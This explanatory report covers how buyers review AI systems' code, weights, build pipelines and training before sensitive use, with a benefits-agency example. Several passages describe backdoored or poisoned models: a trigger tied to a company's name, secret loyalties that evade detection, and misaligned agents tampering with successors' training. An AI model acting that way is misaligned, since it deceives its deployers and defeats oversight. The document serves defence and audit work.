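# Source-code review of AI systems before sensitive deployments

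## What there is to review in an AI system

A source-code review of an AI system is an inspection of the parts behind its user interface, usually requested by an organisation that is about to use the system for sensitive work. The name comes from ordinary software, where the source code, the instructions that programmers write and can read, determines nearly everything a program does. It fits AI systems less well because a language model's answers depend mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which nobody can read like a program. A review therefore has to cover much more than code.

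Suppose a benefits agency wants a language model to summarise its fraud files, which hold bank records and the names of informants. The agency is the buyer, which would deploy the system and bear the harm if someone had compromised it. The company that developed the model is the provider, and nobody can inspect anything without its consent. Few of the agency's staff could make sense of such a system, so it may send a reviewer from a government security body or a specialist firm. An engineer at the provider who is authorised to log in might take a bribe to keep a certain care company out of the summaries, which is the kind of risk that security specialists call the insider threat.

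### The parts of the system

The reviewer cannot read everything. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running an AI system. The set pulls in 11,508 packages and amounts to about 392 million lines of code. Even the code that a provider writes itself can be extensive. When Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the leak contained around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. It exposed the software around the model, including its tools, its permission rules and the layer that coordinates several agents, according to cloudmagazin (2026).

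When a fraud file enters the system, serving code receives it, passes it to the model and returns the answer. A reviewer can learn from this code whether the system keeps the file afterwards and whether it sends a copy to another company. To find out which version of the model answers, the reviewer also needs the routing settings, which can send requests to a different model without any change to the one under review, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out. Safety filters check the text on its way in and out, and block or rewrite it. The reviewer can learn from their rules and thresholds what the provider has decided to stop, and how far tests of the bare model might mislead, since a filter can make the finished system behave quite differently.

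The system prompt is standing text that the provider places before whatever the user types. It is in plain language, so a reviewer who reads it would immediately see an instruction such as one to leave certain matters out of summaries. Tool permissions set out which databases, mailboxes and programs the model may use. From these, a reviewer can work out the most that a misbehaving model could do. A model that cannot send messages can still write a false summary, but it cannot email the informants' names to anybody. The system also uses third-party libraries, which the provider installed but did not write. For these, the useful thing to read is the list of names and versions, called a software bill of materials, which a reviewer can compare with public records of known vulnerabilities. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity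 agency and its foreign partners, sets out what the list should contain.

A review can also cover the training code, the training data and the model's weights. The training code shows which datasets were used, what the training rewarded and which tests a version had to pass before release. The training data shows what the model had the chance to learn from, down to single documents, but a large model's data can run to trillions of words, and nobody reads more than a sample. The weights are meaningless to a human reader, but a reviewer can run the model and measure what happens inside it, or compute a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that will later show whether anyone has replaced the file.

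The build pipeline is the automated system that turns source code into the program the agency installs. A reviewer can learn from its configuration who can change the product and whether a second person must approve the change. The pipeline deserves close attention because an attacker who controls it can insert malicious code and still issue valid signatures. Logs record who changed what, and when. Two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights, so nobody can check a model's history by rebuilding it, and the logs made during training are the only authoritative account.

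A buyer can ask for an inventory of all this before asking to see any of it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in which the cyber agencies of seven countries cooperate, has agreed on minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. These include a hash of each model, the origin of each dataset, the libraries, and the input and output filters. The scheme is voluntary, and the agencies write that such a list is not sufficient by itself. Reviewers may find it most useful for identifying what the provider has not handed over.

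### Why the code can be sound and the model not

Cesarano and Monperrus divide the contents of an AI system into symbolic and trained artefacts. Prompts, scripts and configuration files are symbolic, and a competent person can infer what they will do by reading them. Weights are trained, and inspection alone does not reveal the behaviour they produce, because of how training code sets them. The code takes a batch of examples, measures how far the model's output is from what the examples call for, adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nothing in that loop concerns fraud or care companies, so the same loop, even with every line correct, will produce an honest summariser or a corrupt one depending on the examples.

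OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless instance in which the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. Most bugs in a model can be traced to a specific change, but this habit developed gradually over several generations of models. OpenAI attributed it to the many small incentives that shape what a model does.

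*Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), a study of neural networks that stand in for power-grid calculations, explains what auditors need to test a trained network. With only the source code and a training recipe, an auditor can test just the untrained design, with random weights. To test what the network has learned, the auditor needs the trained weights and the exact preparation of the inputs, down to the order of the columns.

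People have rarely tried to read a large system of this mixed kind. The social network X has published much of the code that picks posts for its users' timelines, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through a repository of some 615,000 lines. They could read a few rules in full, such as a 48-hour age limit on posts. In other places, the release included the logic without the numbers. The code scores a post by adding up predicted likes, replies and so on, each with its own weighting, but all 30 weightings are zero in the published version because X sets the real values elsewhere. Grok, X's language model, classifies posts as spam outside the published code, which receives only the label. In all, they recorded 13 dead ends, where running code depends on something the release does not contain. They also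 found 36 references to missing settings in old code that the current system never reaches, and they would have reported on mechanisms X had abandoned if they had not checked for this.

Many of these gaps exist because X chose what to publish, and a buyer with a contract to offer could probably get some of them filled. The buyer could ask for the 30 numbers. It could also ask for Grok's prompts, but they would not show how Grok gets from a post to a verdict, because that step takes place inside the weights. Reviewers also have little experience to draw on. Bekavac and Mayer cite a survey of 176 studies that audited algorithms, only one of which had inspected source code directly.

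### Levels of access

What a reviewer can learn therefore depends on what the provider lets them do with the model as well as what it lets them read. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the terms for different kinds of access and makes the argument that later proposals for deeper access build on. With black-box access, the reviewer can only send inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access gives the reviewer full access to the weights, the activations (intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer) and the gradients (how the result would shift if an input or a weight changed), and lets them train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, including source code,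 training data, documentation and the provider's own test results. Providers who fear theft can grant "de facto" white-box access, which lets the reviewer run any computation on the weights but not copy them.

White-box access, as Casper and colleagues define it, does not include source code, although software testers use "white-box" to mean that they have the code. A buyer who wants both white-box access and source code therefore needs to ask for each.

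Their case against black-box testing is that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so testers try the ones they think of. Any failure they find is real, but finding none shows little, especially about behaviour that someone has hidden behind a trigger testers would not guess. Access to the model's internals allows a different sort of evidence. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. From outside, the auditor can only hold conversations and compare them. Internal access lets the auditor check whether the model's activations differ between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can tell the two apart, the model has nothing on which to base the pandering. The authors concede that such methods are imperfect. Their claims about source code are milder. They value it chiefly because it saves auditors from re-creating set-ups that took the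 developer weeks or months to get right.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also note that the same model can behave very differently from one deployment to the next, so clean results from black-box tests in another setting may not carry over to a buyer's own.

Some audits, however, would not require vendors to disclose their weights. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes a routine audit of clinical prediction networks by a language model that had a calculator and could query the networks, but did not have the model files. But a small clinical network takes a limited set of measurements, which an auditor can vary one at a time. A fraud file is free text, and the agency has no comparable way to work through the possibilities.

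In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed a scale of three access levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, partly to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires for outside evaluators. Each level includes all the access offered by the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
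|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries, also to versions from partway through training and versions without safety training; the model's reasoning text; filters on or off | System prompt, tools and permissions, topics left out of the training data, design and performance of the safeguards | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: further training on the evaluator's data, output probabilities, the filters' responses | Tool configurations, settings used in operation, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 working days |
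| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, full access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, design of the software around the model, full internal reports, employees' access rules | More than 20 working days |

The scale is meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and the agency should not mistake it for a code review. No level lists source code, the build pipeline or the log of changes, and the closest item is the set of rules on employees' access at AL3. A buyer needs less permission to review open models. Anyone has white-box access to a model whose weights are public, and the data and training recipe are also public for the models that *OPEN-1B* (2026) classes as open source.

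### What the agency wants to know

The agency may want to know whether the system has exploitable flaws, such as a mistake in the serving code that lets another customer open the agency's files. The provider and the agency both want to find such flaws. The source code, the list of libraries and the tool permissions are the most useful materials for the reviewer, and each flaw they find helps even if they read only part of the code.

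A reviewer checking whether the provider has hidden something faces a different problem, because the provider chooses the evidence that could count against it. The reviewer needs some assurance that nothing is missing and that the code under review is what will actually run. They also need the weights and the training data, because a model can have behaviour that appears nowhere in the code.

The agency may trust the company and still want to know whether one insider could alter the system unnoticed. An insider may be able to do this even if the code has no faults. A reviewer examines the build pipeline, access rules and approval records to see whether any one person can change the training data or the weights, release the result and edit the log afterwards.

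Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe what an attacker might do with such an opening. They separate sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it work for someone else. A sabotaged summariser would miss things in general, which ordinary accuracy tests would show. The mildest form of subversion, a political slant, is also fairly easy to find because it appears whenever someone asks about politics. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays dormant until a condition chosen by its author is met. The engineer would train the model to summarise properly unless the care company's name appears, and tests without the name would not reveal the problem. A secret loyalty has no trigger to look for, since the model serves its patron in many kinds of situations and works out for itself how to avoid detection. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models did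 not yet have the situational awareness and agency for this but might acquire them in the near future.

The paper considers four types of attacker. It rates nation-states as the most likely, because they have money, skill and a record of similar operations. It rates insiders as moderately likely. Executives are a particular concern because they can override security controls and pass off unusual access as business, though junior engineers handle training data and weights every day with less scrutiny. Misaligned AI agents, which have goals their developers did not intend, could tamper with the training of their successors. Terrorist groups could manage crude attacks through public data. The paper leaves out criminals who want money because ransomware and theft pay better. That seems too quick for the benefits agency, since a company under investigation for fraud has a financial reason to pay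 for a doctored summary.

How much of an attack a reviewer could see depends on the attacker's route. Anyone can plant text on public websites and hope that a provider trains on it. This form of data poisoning needs no access to the company and leaves its code unchanged, and very little poisoned text has to reach the training data. Researchers at Anthropic used 250 documents to put a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne calculate from that figure that an attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens (fragments of words) in a corpus of 100 trillion, or 0.00029 per cent of the whole, if a filter caught 99.9 per cent of the poison. They assume that 250 documents would still be enough for a model several hundred times larger than any in the experiment.

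Data for the later stages of training is mostly private, so poisoning it generally takes an insider, who can study the filters first. A tamper-proof log of changes to those datasets would show whose account added the material. An insider could also put a backdoor's trigger in the system prompt, or train a corrupted model separately and swap it for the real one. Signed hashes of the weights would expose the swap. Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to authorise every release, with a record of who approved it and which tests were run first. That would hinder a lone engineer more than an executive with the authority to waive the rule.

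## When to ask for a review and how it is arranged

### Whether a review is worth its cost

A review takes weeks of specialists' time and tries the provider's patience, so the benefits agency should only ask for one if the result could change what it does. The value of a review depends on the chance that something is wrong with the system (p), the chance that a review would find it when cheaper checks would not (d), the chance that the agency would then act (a), and the loss it would avoid by acting (L). Their product, p × d × a × L, is a rough ceiling on what the agency should pay.

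Suppose, for illustration, that the agency sees a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw in how the provider stores its files, expects a leak to cost £3 million, and thinks a review would catch half of such flaws. If the agency is certain to act on what the review finds, the review is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 × £3 million, or £150,000. A model doctored to protect a care company is much less likely and harder to detect. With a chance of 0.5 per cent, a one-in-five detection rate and a loss of £20 million, looking for it is worth £20,000. If the review costs £75,000, the search for ordinary flaws justifies it, but the search for a doctored model alone would not. Nobody knows these probabilities well, and the 0.5 per cent could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the calculation still helps the agency see which of its guesses the decision depends on.

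Reducing the loss often costs the agency less than investigating the provider. The agency can withhold tools the model does not need, or have staff read one file in twenty in full, chosen at random, and compare it with the summary. If the care company appears in 40 files, the chance that staff read at least one of them is about 87 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). For this fraud, a random check might work better than any inspection of the provider's code, and it would keep working after every update.

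Reviews by consent are most useful when the buyer believes the provider is honest but doubts its competence or worries about one of its employees, because the provider's management then wants to know the answer too. A buyer who trusts the provider completely has little reason to ask for a review. One who thinks the company itself is dishonest may also gain little, since the company decides what the reviewer sees.

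Cheaper sources of evidence each cover part of the question. A security certificate shows that an auditor checked the company's general controls, such as how it grants and removes staff access, but usually does not show whether anyone has altered this particular model. Testing the model from the outside can show how well it summarises, within the limits of black-box access that Casper and colleagues describe. The agency could also download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. This would keep the files in the building and prevent the provider's engineers from changing the model afterwards, but any backdoor already in the weights would still be there.

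Finally, the agency has to be able to act on what the review finds. Before it signs a contract, it can delay, insist on repairs or go to a competitor. Once it has moved its caseload to the new system and dismissed the old supplier, it might have only a one-in-five chance of acting on a serious flaw. A review that would be worth £150,000 if the agency could act on it is then worth £30,000, and the agency should probably not commission it.

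### What authorities can demand and what buyers can ask for

A buyer has no general right to see a provider's code. It can make a review a condition of the contract, but the provider can decline. Regulators have stronger powers in some places, but they inspect for their own purposes and do not pass the code on to customers.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains two such powers. Article 74(13) covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems used to decide who is eligible for public benefits. It lets a national market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether products on sale comply with the law, obtain a system's source code by giving reasons. The authority must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and must have either exhausted testing and checks based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient.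 Article 74(12) gives the authority fuller access to documentation and training data, which for a language model may well be more informative than source code. The authority can obtain code under Article 74(13) only once the high-risk requirements apply to a system, and a tool that only summarises fraud files might fall outside the high-risk category.

Article 92 covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models that many products use. It lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the information it has requested is not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating risks on a European scale. The Commission can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide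 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Both articles require officials to protect trade secrets, so a benefits agency might learn that an authority had found a breach, but it would not receive the code.

Trade agreements limit when governments can demand source code. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each country from making access to source code a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of software owned by a person of another member. The same rule covers an algorithm expressed in that code. A regulator or court may still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or proceeding, with safeguards against disclosure. Mexico could not, for example, make every Canadian AI company deposit its code before selling to Mexican hospitals, but a Mexican regulator could ask for the code of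 one hospital system it was investigating. The chapter also exempts government procurement, so an agency that asks for a review as a customer does not breach it. The article was written with ordinary software in mind, and it is unclear whether a model's weights count as source code or as an algorithm.

US federal agencies mostly rely on their position as customers. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management policy for the government, issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. It directs agencies to seek contracts that protect their data, avoid dependence on one vendor and let them keep monitoring a system's performance. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies buy through, then spent much of 2026 turning such aims into a standard contract clause.

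GSA's first draft, published in March as *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to supply existing documentation on request and in confidence, including material on the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters". The draft did not mention source code, and companies objected to how much they might have to disclose. The revised draft in June made clear that contractors would not have to disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to the law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

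The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing rules that applies while formal rulemaking follows (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Agencies may run automated tests of the model and suspend its use at any time. Contractors must still provide some documentation and testing methods on request (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*), although these relate more to political bias than to security. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so a contractor could not rely on standard terms that forbid customers from testing its product.

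The testing right covers the system as the contractor has configured it for government users. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) considers this more useful than a demonstration on a separate copy. Agencies can also obtain records of which model handled a request and which people had access, as far as the system keeps them. If a change weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful, the contractor must report it within seven days of identifying it. The deadline would therefore not start if a bribed engineer altered the summariser and nobody else at the company noticed.

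The clause also applies to the company that trained the model only in limited cases. Nvidia, the chip-maker, argued during the consultation that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final text covers subcontractors only if they handle government data. A developer that licenses its model to a contractor and never handles the agency's files would therefore seem to have no obligations to the agency under the clause, even though it holds the training code and the records of how it made the weights. An agency that wants to see these has to negotiate for access, preferably before the contractor chooses its supplier.

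### What the provider stands to lose

A provider with no backdoor to hide may still have reasons to refuse a review. If it spent heavily on a training method, it could lose its advantage when a reviewer later works for a competitor. A list of unrepaired flaws would help anyone who wanted to attack the provider's other customers. Each reviewer with a login could steal or alter something, which slightly increases the insider risk that the review is meant to reduce. The provider's best engineers must also spend days answering questions, and agreeing to one customer's request makes the next one harder to refuse.

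In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to rank the security worries among these by seriousness. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. The paper covers independent evaluators of closed models but not government regulators, so it fits a specialist firm working for the benefits agency better than an official inspection.

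Its access–risk matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. High means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access, medium means that the access helps the attacker but is not the main route, and low means that it contributes only indirectly. The ratings below cover the six harms that matter most in a review. A dash means that the matrix marks the combination as not applicable.

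| What the outsider can reach | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering | Accidental leak | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to queries | Medium | Low | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Weights and activations, read-only | High | Medium | – | High | Medium | – |
| Weights and safety controls, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | Medium | Medium | High |
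| System prompts and settings | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| The provider's test results | – | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and surrounding software | – | – | – | – | – | High |
| Servers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The matrix also covers bypassing the model's safety training and using the model to cause damage in the world, two harms that involve misuse of its abilities. Across all eight harms, Hurel and colleagues judge that the most dangerous kind of access is the power to change a model's internals. Reviewers seldom need that power over the live system, because they can use a separate copy for any experiment that involves further training.

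The risk of accidental leaks is rated high for weights, training data and test results, all of which a thorough reviewer would want to see. The risk of theft of the whole model is rated high only for read access to the weights. A provider may therefore have as much to fear from a careless reviewer as from a dishonest one. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting what they could do with the files, and the complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues cite this as an example of accidental exposure. It is a good argument against handing out copies, but a much weaker one against letting people inspect a model on the provider's own machines.

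The matrix has no row for source code. The closest comparison is training data, which the paper rates as high for rebuilding a model because the methods, data pipelines and alignment techniques form the blueprint. Training code contains much of the same blueprint, so it probably deserves the same rating. Serving code is less valuable to a competitor, although an attacker could search it for flaws. A buyer mainly worried about leaks of its own files can ask for only the serving code, which the provider has less reason to refuse.

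The paper describes its ratings as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Its examples of real incidents mostly involve other kinds of access. In one, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the hardware and software of the company's AI data centres. The case shows that such information is worth stealing, but it does not show how often a vetted reviewer would try, because the accused was on Google's own staff.

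### From scope to report

Negotiations over a review go more easily when the buyer starts with its questions and uses them to decide which materials to request. The benefits agency might ask whether anyone outside it can read its files, and whether one person at the provider could alter the summaries unnoticed. The two sides can then use an inventory of the system's components to agree which parts bear on those questions. They should record the version of each part, with a hash of the weights file, so that nobody can later dispute what the reviewers saw. If the agency buys through an integrator, a company that builds products on other firms' models, the model's developer has to agree as well.

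The buyer should choose the reviewers, and the provider should be able to object to individuals for stated reasons, such as recent work for a competitor. The agency's own staff know best what would harm the agency. A specialist firm has the skills they lack, though it may hope for business from the same provider later. A government security body has fewer commercial ties but may have no time for a single agency's summariser. Hurel and colleagues recommend security screening the people involved and checking the evaluators' own security before giving them access. If the provider pays, as Huawei did for the centre that examined its equipment for Britain, the contract should prevent it from dismissing the reviewers or withholding payment over their findings.

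Confidentiality terms have to cover notes, screenshots and what the reviewers remember. The RUSI paper suggests clauses on intellectual property, destruction of data and competing work. A broad ban on competing work would exclude many of the best reviewers, since a specialist firm probably serves several AI companies. A narrower promise, that the firm will not use what it learns to build or improve a model, protects the provider almost as well. The reviewers need protection too, because attempts to break into a system can look like a crime. The paper proposes liability waivers, or safe-harbour terms, for good-faith research.

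The review then takes place in a room like the ones TikTok set up for inspecting its code, where reviewers can search and run the material but cannot copy it out. The paper's equivalent is a no-export environment with multi-factor login, recorded sessions and accounts that expire automatically. The recordings let the provider investigate a leak, but they also show it which files interest the reviewers. An insider who saw them could hide evidence before the reviewers reached the relevant log. It would be safer for someone outside the engineering team to hold the recordings until the review ends.

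Reviewers can learn little by only scrolling through code. The contract should list the tools they may bring, including programs that trace how data moves through the code, their own scripts, and enough computing power to run the model under review repeatedly. They may also use an AI model to read code, provided that it runs inside the review room, because an outside service would receive a copy of everything they showed it. There should be a quick process for approving new tools, since nobody can predict at the start everything the reviewers will need.

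Reviewers also need to talk to the engineers who built the system. An engineer can explain in ten minutes something reviewers might spend days working out, such as why a service account has permission to replace the model. Reviewers should ask more than one person the same questions and check the answers against the logs, particularly if they are looking for signs of an insider.

The provider and the agency should agree in advance who learns of a finding first. The reviewers can report an ordinary flaw to both at the same time, and to other people only after the provider has had time to fix it, which security researchers call coordinated disclosure. The provider may correct factual mistakes in the report but should not be able to edit its conclusions. If the reviewers suspect an insider, they should report to a named senior person outside the suspect's line of management, and to the agency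 at the same time in case the suspect is an executive.

A right to publish matters most to public bodies, which may have to explain to a court or a legislature why they trusted a system. GSA's March draft would have barred the government from releasing a contractor's confidential documents unless a specific law required it. A reasonable compromise is a confidential report with the technical details and a short public summary of the version reviewed, the questions asked, the materials withheld and the conclusion. The provider has a fixed period to request that trade secrets be removed from the summary, and then the agency can publish it.

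A review report starts to go out of date with the next update. The final GSA clause requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer a replacement model alongside the old one for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. In practice, the model's developer often sets the timetable. Zava notes that Anthropic gave customers 61 days' notice before retiring one of its Claude models on 30 November 2026, which would leave only five days to spare after an eight-week review. The agency therefore needs a shorter procedure for updates. When code changes, reviewers can read just the lines that differ from the last version. They cannot do this with new weights, so they must repeat their tests of the model and check that the provider followed its approval rules.

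If the provider refuses, the agency should ask which part it objects to. The provider may accept a reviewer that both sides trust, a smaller set of files, or an existing audit report that the agency reads under supervision. Withholding the training code is understandable for a summariser, but refusing to explain who can change the model is harder to excuse, since the answer reveals almost nothing about how to build one. If no compromise is possible, the agency can limit what the system sees, run a different model on its own servers, or buy from another provider. It should also put its reasons in writing, so that whoever renews the contract knows what nobody has checked.

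### A review plan for the benefits agency

The illustrative plan below assumes that the provider consents, the summariser cannot send messages, and the agency has eight weeks before it must sign. The team consists of a security lead and a lawyer from the agency, plus two software security engineers and a machine-learning specialist from an outside firm.

| Week | Work | Staff | Person-days | Deliverable |
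|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Agree questions, materials and terms | Security lead 4, lawyer 4 | 8 | Signed scope, inventory and confidentiality agreement |
| 2 | Screen reviewers and try out the review room | Security lead 2 | 2 | Approved names and a working set of tools |
| 3–4 | Read serving code, tool permissions and the list of libraries | Security engineers 8 each | 16 | Ranked list of flaws, with evidence |
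| 4–5 | Examine the build pipeline, access rules and logs | One security engineer 6, security lead 4 | 10 | Chart of who can change what, and who must approve it |
| 4–5 | Read prompts and filters, and test the model | Machine-learning specialist 10 | 10 | Test results and hash of the weights |
| 5 | Interview the provider's engineers | One security engineer 2, machine-learning specialist 2 | 4 | Record of answers checked against logs |
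| 6 | Write the report and correct factual errors | Three outside reviewers 3 each | 9 | Confidential report and two-page public summary |
| 8 | Check repairs | One security engineer 3 | 3 | List of flaws closed and still open |

The work would take 62 person-days and cost £74,400 at £1,200 a day, not counting the perhaps 12 days that the provider's own engineers would spend on it. The plan leaves out the training code and most of the training data, because reading them would take far longer and would probably not reveal a doctored model. For the model tests, the specialist would give the system pairs of fraud files that differ only in the company's name, and check whether the summaries are more favourable for one name than the other. A random selection of companies would miss most backdoors of this kind, so the agency should include every care company in its current caseload.

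The agency should decide before week three what it will do with the results. If a flaw exposed the agency's files to other customers, the agency would delay the contract until the engineers confirmed the repair. If an employee could replace the model without a colleague's approval, the agency would require a second approver and continue to check one file in twenty by hand. If the provider withheld the access logs, the agency could still use the system for closed cases, with the informants' names removed.

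## Whether the reviewed code is the system that runs

The agency's reviewers will read the code in weeks three and four, and the summariser will start running on the provider's servers some weeks later. The agency can use findings about that code to judge the summaries only if four things are true. The installed software has to come from the code the reviewers read. The weights have to come from the training code and data that the provider described, the servers have to run those weights, and the model has to behave in use as it did in tests.

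### From source code to installed software

A compiler, which is itself a program, translates source code into machine instructions, and customers install the translation, called the binary. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, how an attacker could exploit this step. He described a compiler altered to add a second password, known only to him, whenever it translated the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he described a second alteration, which made the compiler insert both alterations into the new compiler whenever it translated a clean copy of its own source. Thompson could then delete both from the source. A reviewer could read the source of the login program and the compiler line by line, find nothing wrong, compile both again, and still get a login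 program that accepted Thompson's password. He added that the same trick would work in lower-level tools, down to the microcode inside a processor, and would be harder to find there.

The best-known reply is David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). A reviewer who suspects a compiler A, and has its source s, compiles s with a second compiler, T, written by other people. The resulting compiler should do the same job as A, although its instructions will differ because T generates code differently. The reviewer then compiles s again with this new compiler. If c(s, X) stands for the output of compiling s with compiler X, the reviewer checks whether c(s, c(s, T)) is identical to A, bit for bit. A match means that A corresponds to its source. T need not be trustworthy in general, as long as it does not contain a trick aimed at s. The source may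 still contain something malicious, but a reader has a chance of finding it.

Wheeler's check works only if the same input always compiles to the same output. Many ordinary builds don't meet this condition because they record the time of compilation, the names of folders on the developer's machine, or the order in which the disk listed the files. A reproducible build removes these variations, so anyone using the same source, tools and instructions gets identical files. Reviewers can then show binary equivalence by building the software themselves and comparing hashes. Huawei's British reviewers tried for years to do this. TikTok planned to have Oracle build its apps from the code Oracle had inspected.

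The SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, shows why the build needs its own check. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, put a program on the server that built Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring product. When an Orion build started, the program replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, then restored the original after the compiler had finished. SolarWinds signed the result with its genuine key and sent it out as an update, which up to 18,000 customers installed. A reviewer who read every line in the company's repository would have found the clean file. Comparing the release with a reproducible build from a separate machine would have exposed the difference. In the 2024 xz attack, part of the malicious code was likewise in the release archive but missing from the public repository.

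The benefits agency's security engineers could therefore ask to rebuild the serving code in the review room. Much of it is probably written in Python, which developers do not compile in advance, but it calls compiled libraries for the arithmetic. A typical system has thousands of packages, so nobody would rebuild them all. The engineers might rebuild only the few that handle the agency's files unencrypted, and compare the hashes of the rest with the publishers' hashes.

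### From training code to weights

Training resembles compilation in that code and data go in and weights come out. The equivalent of a reproducible build would be to train the model again and compare the two sets of weights. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), which tries to extend reproducible builds to AI, describes two kinds of obstacle. The first is that training software makes random choices, such as the order in which it reads the data. Engineers can repeat these choices by recording the seed from which the computer generates its random numbers. The second, which causes more trouble, is the hardware. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change its answer. In standard double precision, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 comes to 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) comes to 0 because rounding discards the 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) add up long lists of numbers in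 an order that depends on the chip and the software version. The discrepancies are usually tiny, but they can grow over a long run because each training step starts from the weights the last one produced.

Engineers disagree about how serious the irreproducibility of machine learning is. The US Software Engineering Institute considers it largely a myth that careful engineering can dispel, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*. One research team reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. But the developers of PyTorch, the most widely used training software, do not promise identical results across GPU types or PyTorch versions. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved exact replication across three types of Nvidia GPU by computing at higher precision, rounding the intermediate results, and passing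 on a record of the rounding decisions. The larger of their two models had 117 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a commercial language model.

*OPEN-1B* goes further and presents a language model whose entire pretraining run anyone can check. Its developers fixed the order of every operation and released the data, the code and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for every 100 steps. A sceptic can re-run any step on an ordinary processor or a consumer graphics card and should get the same bits. However, this method makes the model's central matrix multiplications several times slower than the standard version. A company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run is unlikely to accept that slowdown for an auditor, and no agency would pay for a second run even if it were certain to match.

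Reviewers can check part of a run instead. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes that the provider arrange the hashes of its training data and checkpoints in a tree, in which each hash is computed from those below it. The top hash then commits the provider to all of them. The reviewer later picks some stretches of the run, and the provider must produce their data and weights. The reviewer checks these against the tree, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the result with the provider's checkpoint. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, discusses a similar scheme and notes that the provider would probably refuse to show a verifier its data and weights. A review room might reduce that reluctance.

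If tampering affected k of the n stretches of a training run and the reviewer re-runs m at random, the chance of including at least one affected stretch is about 1 − (1 − k/n)^m. If the reviewer repeats 50 of 1,000 stretches, using a twentieth of the original computation, the chance is 92 per cent if 50 stretches were affected but only 22 per cent if five were. The reviewer would also have to allow for rounding differences when comparing results, unless the provider trained the model as carefully as Open-1B, and an attacker might hide a small change within that allowance.

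*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) also uses a kind of evidence that takes less compute to check. A model temporarily overfits to its latest training data, so a checkpoint should predict a document a little better if the document was in recent batches. A reviewer can use this to check whether the provider really trained on the data it listed. The provider also commits to a random seed in advance, which stops it from trying many seeds and keeping a convenient one. In the paper's experiments, the procedures caught every attack then known from earlier work on the problem.

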